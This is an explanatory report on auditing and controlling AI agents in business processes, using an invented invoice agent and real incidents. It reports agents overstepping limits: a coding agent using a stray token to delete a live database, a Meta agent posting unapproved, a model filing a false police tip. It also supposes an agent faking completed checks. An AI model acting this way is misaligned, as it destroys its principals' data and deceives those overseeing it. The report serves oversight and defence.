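# Auditing and controlling AI agents deployed in an organisation's processes

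## What an AI agent in a business process is, and what auditing and controlling it mean

An AI agent is software built on an AI model, today usually a large language model, that pursues a given goal by choosing and taking actions through tools, without a person directing each step. Companies and public bodies have begun to let agents carry out parts of everyday processes, such as matching invoices, granting refunds or changing customer records. A process is the set of linked activities, by people and machines, through which an organisation produces a result such as a paid invoice. Auditing an agent means examining evidence of what it did, and of the arrangements around it, to judge both against the organisation's rules. Controlling it means setting up measures that prevent, detect or correct unwanted actions. Most of the vocabulary comes from accountants, who audited and controlled the work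 of human clerks and ordinary software long before language models existed.

The word "agent" is less settled. *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026), a manifesto by eighteen researchers from universities and firms such as IBM and SAP, also counts human workers, robots and plain scripted programs as agents. In this report, "agent" always means an AI agent. The manifesto also acknowledges that people in companies may use the word for any tool with a language model inside it. A chatbot that drafts a reply for an employee to send would not qualify under the definition above, because the employee takes the action.

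Any figure on how common agents are depends on how loosely the term is defined. *The state of AI in 2026*, from the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), has the most useful figures for 2026. It reports a survey of 1,719 people, conducted in May and June, that defined agents as AI systems that can plan and execute several steps of a workflow on their own, which is close to the definition used here. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents (the stage after experiments and pilots) in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations was 22%. The share scaling agents did not exceed 12% in any single business function.

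Respondents were describing their own employers, and McKinsey sells advice on the subject. The sample also leans heavily towards users of AI, with nearly nine in ten respondents reporting regular use of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper based on nationally representative data, put the share of American firms using any AI in a business function at 18% between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. The 40% is therefore probably best taken as a rough figure for large companies, and it doesn't measure how much of their work the agents do.

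### An invented company and its invoice agent

The example from here on is an invented company that receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month. It wants its agent to match each invoice to a purchase order (the company's record of what it ordered and at what price), post it (enter it in the accounts), and release the payment if the amount is €5,000 or less. The 8% of invoices above that amount, 800 a month, go to a clerk. The agent may therefore pay up to 9,200 invoices a month without anyone looking at them first.

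The agent works through a service account, a login that belongs to a program instead of an employee. The account gives it six tools:

- read mailbox
- read purchase orders
- create supplier
- edit supplier bank details
- post invoice
- release payment

A tool is a function or service that the agent can call to read or change something outside itself. The mailbox and purchase-order tools only read data. The other four change the company's records or move its money. Two of those, creating suppliers and editing bank details, are not part of the job as the company describes it.

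### How the agent works, and why nobody can read its decisions in advance

Suppose an invoice for €1,840 arrives by email. An ordinary program wrapped around the language model assembles a text containing the company's instructions, the goal, a description of each tool and the contents of the invoice. The model takes this text as input and produces more text. If the output names a tool and gives the values it needs (say, "read purchase orders" with the supplier's name), the program runs that call under the service account and adds the result to the text. The model then processes the longer text and produces the next step. This repeats until the model produces a closing message instead of a tool call, or the program reaches a limit on the number of steps. Calvanese and colleagues describe the same cycle more abstractly as sensing the environment, reasoning about which action serves the goal,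 and acting. In this report, "choose" and "decide" refer only to this cycle when applied to an agent.

Now suppose the supplier has swapped two digits in the order number, so the first search finds nothing. The agent might search again for orders from the same supplier with the same total, find one, post the invoice against it and pay. If the same invoice came with a slightly different email, the agent might leave it for a person instead. The company bought the agent so that nobody would have to write rules for cases like swapped digits, but the lack of a rule also makes the agent's actions harder to audit.

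*Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa, 2026) gives an example of older automation, a software bot that takes an invoice from an email, extracts the data and enters them into another system, following rules that people fixed beforehand. Those rules contain every decision the bot can make. If no rule covers a case, the bot may stop or need a person to step in. An auditor can read the rules, find the one that requires an existing order number, and work out in advance what the bot will do if the number has swapped digits. The auditor can still read the decision logic in a system with thousands of interacting rules, though this may take weeks.

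An agent's instructions are also readable, but they don't determine what it will do. The model turns an instruction such as "match invoices to purchase orders" into a particular tool call using a very large number of numerical parameters, which nobody can read as a list of rules. The behaviour of software built on language models is uncertain in a way that makes it hard to test and debug, which Calvanese and colleagues count among the main technical risks. An auditor therefore has to rely much more on things outside the model, such as which tools the agent has, which limits other systems enforce on it, and the records of what it did.

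The manifesto calls the two arrangements automation and autonomy. Automation means executing predefined tasks exactly as specified. Autonomy means that the agent chooses how to reach a goal, within limits that the organisation sets. The manifesto calls this framed autonomy. Both the manifesto and the paper by Dumas and colleagues (Dumas co-wrote both) argue that companies should build a particular kind of system, so neither is evidence of how well existing agents behave, but the distinction between automation and autonomy doesn't depend on such evidence.

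Real processes mix the two. Dumas and colleagues suggest asking separately who carries out each activity and who steers the process from one activity to the next. A person, a rule-based system or an agent may fill either role. Under their scheme, an employee who registers an invoice while a machine fills in the fields is still doing manual work, because the employee is the main actor. At the invoice company, a fixed rule in another system might send large invoices to the clerk, or the agent might send them because its instructions tell it to. A flowchart would look identical in both cases, but the auditor can read a fixed rule, whereas she has to test what the agent does.

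### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Suppose next that the agent pays €4,300 into a bank account that doesn't belong to the supplier. The supplier complains, and the finance director asks the head of accounts payable (the department that pays suppliers) to explain. The head of accounts payable has accountability, which is a duty to explain and justify conduct to someone entitled to judge it and impose consequences.

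Writers on the subject do not agree on what accountability means. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) surveys the term's use in fields from public administration to health care, and cites one review that found 113 distinct conceptions of it in 217 articles about non-governmental organisations alone. The survey still finds a fairly stable core, in which one party gives an account of a limited area of activity to another party that has some power over it. This happens in three phases. In the information phase, the head of accounts payable reports what happened to the €4,300. In the debating phase, the director asks why nobody noticed that the bank details had changed the day before, and hears the answer. In the judgment phase, she decides what follows, which may be a sanction, repayment to the supplier or a new rule. Accountability has long been linked with auditing.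 According to one historical account cited in the paper, accountability in management grew out of checking the books of a steward who ran an estate for its owner.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines accountability more narrowly. It calls a system accountable if an auditor can determine whether it complied with policy and can assign responsibility for violations. This definition leaves out the debate and the consequences. The paper's other two terms are consistent with the usage here. A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence to reconstruct and judge what it did. The paper divides auditability into five conditions, which range from a usable record of each action to protection of that record against tampering. Auditing means reconstructing the behaviour, checking it against policy and establishing who was responsible. In a company, auditors usually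 look beyond single incidents and also assess whether the controls are well designed and whether they worked over a whole period.

The central claim of Nian and colleagues is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is close to true by definition in their narrow sense of "accountable". The claim needs rewording for the wider sense, in which people still owe an explanation when evidence is missing but cannot give a proper one. For example, the head of accounts payable owes the director an explanation of a payment whether or not the logs exist. If the log shows only that the agent released the payment, without the account number or any trace of who changed it, she can explain it only poorly, and the director will have to judge her explanation by guesswork.

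"Responsibility" is even more confusing, because people use it for both duties and causes. Cranefield and Oren distinguish forward-looking responsibility, the obligation to perform a task, from backward-looking responsibility, a causal link between someone's behaviour and a failure. The clerk has a forward-looking responsibility for the 800 large invoices, even when nothing goes wrong. The cause of the €4,300 loss, which is a separate question, might be a fraudulent email, the agent's handling of it, the person who gave the service account the tool for editing bank details, or all of these together. When a group produces an outcome, it can be difficult or even impossible to identify whose contribution made it fail, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. A causal link also doesn't establish blame, because the person may have lacked the knowledge or ability to act otherwise.

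In this report, "responsibility" means the duty to see a task through, unless it is explicitly described as responsibility for causing past harm. Many companies divide up work using RACI charts, which record these duties but can't show what caused a loss.

### Controls, and the people who work them

A control is a measure that prevents, detects or corrects an unwanted action, and accountants sort controls by which of the three they do.

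A preventive control stops an action before it takes effect. Calvanese and colleagues mention a purchasing process in which staff can create and pay orders only through a central system that enforces four-eyes approval, meaning a second person has to agree. For the invoice agent, a payment system that rejects any payment above €5,000 from the agent's service account would be a similar control. Such controls cause delays and block some legitimate payments.

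A detective control finds the action afterwards. For example, the company might list every payment to a bank account whose details changed in the previous thirty days, and have someone telephone those suppliers. How well this works depends on the quality of the records and how often the check runs. If the agent begins to misread invoices on the first of the month and the check runs on the last, the agent may have handled some 9,200 invoices in between, far more than a human clerk would have.

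A corrective control limits or repairs the damage, for example by suspending the service account, reversing a posting or asking the bank to recall a transfer. An accounting entry is easy to reverse, but money that has reached a fraudster's account may never come back. For payments, the company therefore can't rely much on correction and has to rely more on prevention.

These terms resemble the categories that Nian and colleagues use for their mechanisms (detect, enforce and recover), but the meanings differ. Their "detect" covers inspecting code and configuration, which an auditor can do before the agent has run. Their "recover" means piecing together evidence after the event, whereas a corrective control would try to get the money back.

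Larger companies usually divide the work on controls among three groups, which auditors often call the three lines. The people who run the process, in the example the accounts payable staff, are responsible for its risks from day to day and operate most of the controls. A risk or compliance function sets requirements for them and challenges how they meet those requirements. Internal audit examines the work of both groups and reports to the board or one of its committees. Internal auditors are not supposed to design or operate controls they will later examine, because they would then be judging their own work.

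Using an agent also involves the engineers who write its instructions and maintain its service account, and it isn't obvious where they fit in this division. They probably belong with those who run the process, even if they work in the IT department, because changing a sentence in the agent's instructions can alter how the company pays its suppliers at least as much as changing the clerk's duties would.

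## Why an audit needs a map of what the agent can do and who answers for it

Suppose an internal auditor finds in the invoice agent's log that the agent changed a supplier's bank details. She can't yet say whether anything went wrong, because the supplier may simply have moved banks. An audit compares what an agent did with a criterion, a statement of what should or should not happen, but the log records only what the agent did. If nobody at the company wrote down whether the agent may edit bank details, she can judge the change only by her own opinion.

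Banks have run into the same problem with agents that shop for consumers. A bank may see what such an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026), a report from a banking conference.

Controls have a related weakness, because a control acts on a known action at a known point. For example, a payment system might enforce a €5,000 limit on payments the agent releases. If the agent wrongly changes a supplier's bank details, and a €12,000 invoice from that supplier then goes to a clerk who checks it and releases the payment from her own login, the money goes to the wrong account. The limit doesn't apply, because the agent didn't release the payment. Whoever set the limit overlooked the agent's tool for editing bank details.

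With older automation, an auditor can check the bot against its script and use the script to see where controls belong. The invoice agent has no such script. Its process diagram shows what the company expects the agent to do, but not what else it could do or which of those actions the company would object to. For example, the agent can edit bank details, but the diagram omits this because it isn't a step in paying an invoice.

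Somebody therefore has to write a map of the particular agent, with its own tools and login. The map lists what the agent can do, what it is allowed to do, what work it has, and who answers for each item.

### Three lists and where they disagree

The agent's possible actions are everything it can technically do with its tools, credentials (passwords and digital keys) and data. Its permitted actions are the possible actions that the organisation's rules allow. Its assigned tasks are the work the organisation has given it in the process. A task can involve several actions, so someone first has to work out which actions each task needs. For instance, matching and paying small invoices needs four of the invoice agent's six tools.

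In a perfectly tight design, the agent could do only what the rules allow, and the rules would allow only what its tasks need, so the lists would match. Few real agents are likely to come close, and the rows where the lists differ are the useful part of the map. The five rows below, for the invoice agent, assume that its instructions forbid it to edit bank details or pay large invoices, and that a manager recently asked it to check whether the goods arrived.

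| Action | Possible? | Permitted? | Needed for an assigned task? | Who answers for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release a payment of €5,000 or less | Yes | Yes | Yes | Head of accounts payable |
| Release a payment above €5,000 | Yes | No | No | Head of accounts payable |
| Edit supplier bank details | Yes | No | No | Nobody |
| Create a supplier | Yes | Yes | No | Head of purchasing |
| Check that the goods arrived | No | Not applicable | Yes | Head of accounts payable |

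The agent can release a large payment but isn't permitted to. Only an instruction stands in the way, and the agent might not follow it. The company can remove the ability by setting a limit in the payment system. It can also accept the risk, which at least means that somebody has made a decision about it.

The agent is permitted to create suppliers, although this isn't part of its assigned work. Perhaps someone expected it to register new suppliers later. If it creates a fictitious supplier from a fraudulent email, an auditor who checks only for broken rules may find none. The permission adds unnecessary risk, and this kind of mismatch is usually the easiest to fix because no work depends on the tool.

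The agent is assigned the check on the goods but can't do it, because it has no access to warehouse records. It might report this. It might also mark the goods as received because the supplier's email mentions a delivery date, so that the failure looks exactly like finished work. Worse, it might find some other way to get to the records. A similar problem arises when a task needs an action that the rules forbid. The agent then has to leave the work undone or break the rule, and its managers may be content with the results for months before they notice which it did.

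The last column matters even where the other columns agree. At the invoice company, purchasing and accounts payable might each believe that the other looks after bank details. Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* describes a real case of this sort from March 2026. An engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted its answer on an internal forum without the engineer's approval. The answer was wrong, and after another employee acted on it, engineers had access for almost two hours to company and user data that they weren't cleared to see. Meta's spokesperson said that the agent had only provided a response, and that the person who acted on it should have known better or checked. That may be fair to the agent, but it doesn't settle whether the engineer who used the agent or the team that had let it post answered for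 the posting.

This comparison of three lists is the report's own and not a published standard, but it resembles existing ideas. Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, which gives a user or program only the access its work needs. Applying it amounts to comparing possible actions with assigned tasks. Nirupam Samanta, a security specialist writing for ISACA, a professional association of IT auditors, asks whether agents should come with "digital contracts" that set out their scope and constraints. Such contracts would cover the permitted actions. He separately discusses who owns an agent's decision.

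### Why the same model needs a different map elsewhere

The company that built the language model can't supply the map, because the tools, the login and the rules belong to the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent. They also differ between processes.

Suppose the invoice company builds another agent on the same model to keep its supplier records up to date. Editing bank details is now the agent's main job, so the row that looked worst in the table has "yes" in every column. The dangerous tool for this agent would be "release payment", because an agent with both tools could change an account number and then send money to it. The same tool can also give access to different information. "Read mailbox" gives the invoice agent invoices, but in the personnel department it would give the same model people's sick notes. An auditor who approved the first agent has learned something about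 how the model behaves, but very little about whether the second agent's access is reasonable.

### The agent that deleted a live database

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage bookings, payments and customer records. It lost its live database on 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. The company was using the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

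ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe a startup's database* recounts the incident from a post by Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS. The agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it came across a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem itself, and used a token (a digital key) for Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, to delete a storage volume that held the live data. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* says the deletion also erased the volume's backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and the outage that followed lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

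Abdelwahab gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found the token in storage on a user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, the broadest of the four levels Railway offers. A narrower token would have covered a single project, or a single environment within it, but Railway concedes that its set-up procedure didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's servers carried out the command as they would for any script with a valid token. A customer who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, whereas a deletion through this programming interface ran immediately.

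Abdelwahab says that the backups only looked unavailable and that the customer has recovered all its data. The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'* reported a partial restoration with significant gaps, possibly because it described an earlier stage. Both main accounts come from parties with a stake in who is blamed, but they agree about the token and the immediate deletion.

A map would have shown that the agent could delete the live volume but had not been assigned to do so. Deleting it was apparently not permitted either, since when Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed safety rules that it had violated. The model generated that explanation after the event, so it is poor evidence of why the agent acted. Crane concluded that system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model, are "advisory, not enforcing". There was probably an earlier mismatch too, because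 the agent had a task that it couldn't complete with the credential at hand, and it worked around this by using a token that nobody had meant it to use.

A map based on the tools that PocketOS intended to give the agent would have missed the token. To include it, someone would have had to search the agent's machine for stored keys and find out what each could do. The second step was feasible. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a different volume deleted on 13 April, a Railway employee pointed to documentation stating that the command permanently deletes a volume and all its data. If the map had included a row reading "delete any storage in the account, at once and for good", someone might well have replaced the token with a narrower one or kept a copy of the data with another provider.

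The map could not have slowed down Railway's deletions; Railway itself later extended the 48-hour window to deletions through the interface. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Crane put more weight on surrounding systems like Railway's than on the model's decisions. One lesson Abdelwahab draws is that token scopes should match the task, which again means comparing the agent's possible actions with its assigned work.

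Amazon had a similar dispute over an outage in December 2025. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, people familiar with the matter said that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had decided to delete and recreate an environment. TechTarget notes that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. The company blamed an engineer's "broader permissions than expected" and called this an access control problem that any developer tool could have caused.

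Amazon's defence is a good argument for a map, because someone evidently had an expectation about those permissions that nobody had checked against the permissions themselves. Amazon is also right that such mismatches existed before agents. Abdelwahab thinks agents make them more dangerous, because agents follow what they are asked to do less closely than people do. This is a provider's impression, and he gives no measurements. According to The Decoder, Amazon told reporters it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more frequent with AI tools.

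### What process practitioners say they want

Business process professionals have asked for much of what a map contains. In *Practitioner Perspectives on Agent Governance in Business Processes*, Vu, Klievtsova and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 of them from several industries. The interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes and followed a loose set of questions, and some were held in pairs or groups. The researchers, two of whom work at the software company SAP, sorted passages from the transcripts into categories drawn partly from their research questions and partly from what the interviewees brought up.

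The interviewees considered it crucial to define an agent's role, responsibilities and limits. One compared the agent to a full-time employee, who would also need a framework for handling difficulties. Most of their advice on limits was based on risk. An agent could prepare data alone, but people should oversee critical decisions. The company should be able to set autonomy separately for each area and raise it as trust grows. The interviewees held developers, business leaders and the organisation using the agent responsible for failures, with the organisation bearing ultimate responsibility. They named key users and application owners as the first people to contact when something goes wrong.

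There is less agreement in the quotations about particular actions. In one, an agent autonomously corrects mismatched product codes and prices in the company's master data (its basic records on products, customers and suppliers). In another, agents may not change source systems autonomously, because different teams manage those systems and have to coordinate. Many companies keep their master data in source systems, so the two positions can conflict. A general rule such as "autonomy for low-risk work" won't settle this, so someone has to decide for each action whether an agent may take it autonomously.

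None of the 22 interviewees had practical experience with agents, and only 10 knew the term "agentic AI" used in the interviews. They also came mostly from selected multinationals. The study is therefore decent evidence of what experienced people expect to need, but it does not show that writing it down prevents incidents. Ackerman (2025), in *Perceptions of Agentic AI in Organizations*, found a similar preoccupation with control in an online survey of 44 AI professionals working with large North American organisations. The survey also found that organisations were unclear about how agents differ from other generative AI, which suggests that some would struggle to say what belongs on the map.

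### Nobody can list everything an agent might do

This objection is correct if "everything" means every path. With six tools, the invoice agent has 7,776 (6^5) possible sequences of five calls, not counting the choice of supplier or amount. Many agents are far less constrained. Samanta notes in an article for ISACA that agents can write and deploy code and create new identities (accounts for programs). In one of his hypothetical scenarios, an agent creates hundreds of short-lived identities that disappear before anyone can review them.

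A map doesn't need to list every path an agent could take, though, if it lists the effects. Whatever steps the agent takes to "edit supplier bank details", the result is a changed account number in one database. For an agent that writes code, the row might be "change any file in this folder and send any request to these three servers". This is much coarser, but an auditor can still use it to see where to look, and an engineer can use it to see what to restrict. For an agent that can create accounts, the row to worry about is "create accounts", together with the most powerful rights a new account could have.

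Combinations of tools are harder to assess than single tools. Creating a supplier and releasing a payment may each look harmless, but an agent that can do both can pay a supplier that doesn't exist. A few people can discuss all 15 pairs formed by six tools in one meeting, but fifty tools form 1,225 pairs, which is probably too many for anyone to discuss carefully.

A list of banned actions can miss harmful ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic discloses rogue AI incident involving fake homicide tip to police* describes a model that sent a false tip through a police website. Its instructions ruled out creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but didn't explicitly bar it from submitting forms. It is safer to list what the agent may do and forbid everything else. This gives an auditor a clear criterion, although the agent can still take a forbidden action until some system blocks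 it.

Even a careful list will miss things, such as a forgotten token or an unknown software flaw. An auditor should therefore treat the possible actions on a map as a minimum. But a partial list would still have caught the bank-details tool at the invoice company.

### The map becomes paperwork that nobody uses

The PocketOS case gives this objection some support. Railway's documentation already described the deletion command accurately, and the agent used the command anyway. If instructions given directly to a model are only advisory, a table in a shared folder constrains it even less. Companies also keep many registers that someone fills in once a year for an inspection, and a map goes out of date as soon as an engineer adds a tool.

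The map helps by prompting people to make changes. For each row with a mismatch, someone has to decide whether to remove the tool, set a limit in another system, rewrite the rule, drop the task, or name the person who answers for the action. For the invoice agent, this would mean removing two tools and adding a payment limit, which might take a day. The auditor would then check the log against the map.

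Whether companies would use it this way is an open question. Neither Vu and colleagues nor Ackerman measured whether organisations that write down their agents' roles and limits have fewer incidents. An auditor can still find out in a particular company by picking a few rows marked "possible, not permitted", asking what anyone did about them, and checking whether the agent's actual access changed.

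## Listing the agents, their access and their permissions

The invoice agent is fairly easy to list because the company commissioned it and everyone in accounts payable knows it exists. In TechTarget's interview *The AI agent governance gap*, David Baum, who runs the AI governance company Roval, describes three groups of agents that appear with less notice. Developers build agents as side projects that end up doing real work, then change jobs and forget to switch them off. Departments connect agents to outside tools, sometimes with access to systems that other departments manage. Software vendors add agents to products the company already subscribes to, and many of these are on by default.

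Baum thinks the most common answer to a board member who asks how many agents the company has is probably still "I don't know", but he sells software for this problem and gives no counts. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed British financial firms about their use of AI. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had deployed agents, though only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. Third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, and 53% of those the firms rated highly material. The third-party figures cover all AI systems, not only agents, and describe only the firms that took part. Still, a company that lists only what its own engineers built could easily miss half of its most important AI systems.

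### Finding the agents

Most companies already keep lists of their servers, applications and users, but Baum explains how an agent can be missing from all three. An agent that runs as a scheduled function inside someone else's platform has no server for the IT department to list. One subscription product may contain five or ten AI features, each with its own access to data, but appear as a single application. If an agent has a login, the user directory shows the account but not that software is using its permissions on its own, perhaps 200 times an hour.

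The invoice agent would be hard to spot in these lists even if it ran on the company's own equipment. The server list would include the machine, and the application list would include the accounting package. The user directory would list the agent as a service account with a name like "svc-ap-02", among dozens of similar accounts that belong to ordinary scripts. None of these entries would show that a language model chooses the agent's actions.

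A better way to find agents is to search for what they need: a model to call, a login to act with and something to start them. Each of these searches misses some agents, but vendors and staff can identify some of the rest.

| Where to look | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network logs and bills for calls to model providers | Agents that staff or departments built | Agents in purchased software, whose calls leave from the vendor's servers |
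| Service accounts, keys and access grants in each important system | Anything that acts on that system under its own login | Agents that work under an employee's login |
| Scheduled jobs, mailbox rules and workflow tools | Agents that start without a person | Agents that an employee starts by hand |
| Contracts and administrator settings for purchased software | Agents that vendors supply | Features that a vendor adds after the check |
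| Questions to staff | Agents that run under employees' own logins | Agents whose builder has left |

The search through accounts and keys is probably the best place to start, because each system already has a list of them and the company can begin with the systems where an agent could do the most harm. Suppose the invoice company exports every non-human account from its accounting system and finds 14. Eleven belong to fixed scripts, one to the invoice agent, and one to an agent that a purchasing analyst built to chase late deliveries. The last belongs to the vendor of the purchasing software, whose new assistant can create suppliers but was unknown to accounts payable.

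Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the FCA's advice on AI as covering tools that a firm develops itself, tools from third parties, tools embedded in another system, and tools that staff use to support decisions. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) suggests that firms also map their exposure to AI through service providers that depend on it. Many of these systems aren't agents under the definition used here, but a feature that only drafts text is still worth listing because the vendor's next update may let it send what it drafts.

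### What goes into a register entry

After finding an agent, the company can add it to a register, a central list with one entry per agent. Each entry records the facts someone needs to work out what the agent can do. The invoice agent's entry might look like this.

| Field | Entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Match supplier invoices to orders, post them, and pay those of €5,000 or less |
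| Owner | Head of accounts payable, with a named engineer for technical questions |
| Model and version | Provider, exact version, date of the last change |
| Instructions | The full text, with a version number |
| Tools | Read mailbox, read purchase orders, create supplier, edit supplier bank details, post invoice, release payment |
| Data | Invoice mailbox, purchase orders, supplier records |
| Credentials | The service account and every key the agent can reach, each with an expiry date |
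| Stop procedure | Disable the account, hand the queue to a clerk, check for payments the bank hasn't yet sent |

The list should include each agent's model version because a provider can replace the model without changing anything else, and earlier tests may then no longer apply. The stop procedure should explain how to find unfinished work as well as how to disable the agent. If someone disables the agent's account partway through a batch of invoices, some invoices will be posted but unpaid, and a clerk has to know which ones.

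In *The Integrator Advantage*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) propose a shorter document for small and medium-sized companies. Their one-page "agent charter" describes an agent's purpose, users, data sources, allowed and forbidden actions, human owner, success metrics and shutdown procedure. They suggest that a company shouldn't put an agent into production if it can't describe what the agent may do, what it must never do and how people would catch a failure. The charter covers forbidden actions better than the table above, and the company needs that information for its list of permitted actions. However, the charter leaves out the model version, the text of the instructions and the credentials. Koch and Wellbrock cover permissions and changes to models and prompts elsewhere in their governance scheme, but an auditor who receives only the charter would know what the company wanted and very little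 about what the agent can access. This is a position paper without field data, and Koch and Wellbrock acknowledge that their framework still needs validation.

The FCA's *AI in financial services*, published on 19 October 2026, collects examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervisory work, contact with industry and testing programmes. It encourages firms to keep inventories of their AI agents so that they can monitor and manage them, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). The FCA report also treats it as good practice for a firm to be aware of significant model changes from its suppliers, and to include its dependence on AI systems in its plans for keeping services running. According to Mondaq, the FCA will expect a firm to be able to explain who oversees a model from day to day and who is ultimately accountable for it.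 The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* describes later guidance on agents, in which the regulator expects firms to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks these create and what controls they need.

A one-page charter covers part of this, with lines for an owner and a purpose but none for the supplier, notice of model changes or the degree of autonomy. A firm could add those three lines and stay close to one page. The FCA's examples create no new requirements and don't prescribe a single model, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes, so each firm has to choose its own fields.

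When an agent is registered matters as much as what the register records. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA found that some firms had deployed AI tools before they had clear governance, and that adding it afterwards left gaps in accountability. Some also had no formal process for testing and approving uses of AI, which left gaps in documentation. A company can avoid much of this by requiring a register entry before anyone issues an agent a login, though this won't catch an agent that uses an employee's login.

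### What vendors disclose about their agents

For a purchased agent, the company depends on the vendor for several fields in its list. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer and colleagues, 2026) is the best survey of what vendors publish. It documents 30 widely used and highly agentic products in six categories: legal matters, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with the ecosystem, evaluation, and safety. Its main purpose is to describe the market, but a buyer can use the gaps in what vendors publish as a list of questions for the vendor.

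University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that researchers looked for 1,350 pieces of information, 45 for each of 30 products, and found nothing public for 198 of them. According to the paper, 135 of the 240 safety-related fields had no public information. If the 135 are among the 198, vendors left 56% of the safety fields empty and only about 6% of the others. Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI agents* (2026) reports that vendors disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 products and that 23 had no information on third-party testing.

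Safety reports on the underlying language model don't fill this gap. Leon Staufer, the lead author, points out that critical behaviour also comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies. Of the thirteen products that showed what the researchers call frontier levels of autonomy, only four came with any safety evaluation of the agent itself. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* lists these as ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, none of which is a specialised accounting product.

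According to the same page, agents built on business platforms had autonomy levels of 1 to 2 during design and 3 to 5 once deployed, where a higher level means more autonomy. The person who sets up such an agent approves each step and may assume that it always asks for approval. A register filled in from a product demonstration may therefore understate the agent's autonomy in use.

The Index describes products available in late 2025, so some entries will be out of date. It also counts only public information, and a large customer may get more under a confidentiality agreement. In the Bank of England and FCA survey, 81% of respondents relied on vendor assurance and contracts for their highly material third-party systems, which suggests that British financial firms use similar arrangements. A contract can oblige a vendor to answer questions, but the customer still has to ask them. If the vendor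 doesn't answer, the customer should enter "unknown" in that field of the register, so that an auditor doesn't take a blank to mean there is no risk.

### Working out what the agent can really do

An agent's description lists the actions its builders intended, but finding the actions it could take requires starting from its access. An agent can take an action if a tool lets it request the action and a credential makes the receiving system accept the request. Companies often check only the tools or only the credentials.

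An agent's service account can inherit rights that the agent's tools don't use. Suppose the engineer who set up the invoice agent's account saved time by putting it in the accounting system's group for accounts payable clerks. The group has 40 rights, including cancelling a posted invoice and changing a supplier's payment terms. None of the agent's six tools can request those two actions, so the agent can't currently perform them. If someone later adds a tool that sends free-form commands to the accounting system, the agent will be able to use all 40 rights, even though its account hasn't changed. If an administrator expands what clerks may do with an invoice after posting, the agent may also be able to do more through its existing tool, without any change to the agent itself.

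If the invoice agent and three reporting scripts share a service account, the account needs enough rights for all four, and the accounting system's records don't show which of them acted. Koch and Wellbrock cite a Cloud Security Alliance finding that 68% of surveyed organisations couldn't clearly distinguish the activity of people from that of agents. They recommend that an agent in production have its own identity, with explicit delegation, revocable credentials and only the access its work needs. It should never run through a shared account or permanently under a person's identity.

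Some agents act on behalf of whoever is using them, so they can do one thing for a trainee and another for the finance director. The entry for such an agent should list what it can do for the user with the most permissions. These agents commonly get their access in one of two ways. The agent may use the employee's session, in which case the records name only the employee and nobody can tell her actions from the agent's. Or the employee may delegate some of her rights through a token that identifies both her and the agent and expires after, say, an hour. The second way is much easier to audit, but standards for it are still being developed, at least in finance, where the FCA plans to work with industry, other regulators and AI laboratories on a framework that covers agent identity and delegated authority.

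The opposite arrangement, where an agent has stronger rights than the people who send it requests, is also risky. For example, a warehouse employee who can't edit bank details might get the invoice agent to do it by emailing a plausible request. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. For such an agent, the register has to include everyone who can send it text, which for a public mailbox means anyone.

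Permissions are hardest to list for an agent that can run code, because it can write almost any request. Its access depends on the credentials it can find and the systems its machine can reach over the network. A careful list for such an agent therefore begins with a search of the machine for keys, such as the stray token in the PocketOS case.

Finally, one tool may trigger or enable another. If the accounting system pays all posted invoices every night without further checks, an agent that can post invoices can in effect make payments, and taking away its "release payment" tool would change little. An agent that can only read a mailbox can't use the password-reset links that arrive there, but if it also gets a web browser, it could use them to take over other accounts. Somebody has to follow each tool's effects at least one step into the next system, and preferably try the calls in a test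 copy, since documentation of access rights is often out of date.

### Grading the actions

The list may be long, so the company needs a way to decide which actions deserve the most attention. Baum suggests separating how risky an agent's intended behaviour is from its "blast radius", the damage it could do with everything it has access to. The risk of a single action depends mostly on how much money or other value is at stake, whether someone can undo the action, and who suffers if it goes wrong.

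| Tool | Most that is at stake | Can someone undo it? | Who is affected? |
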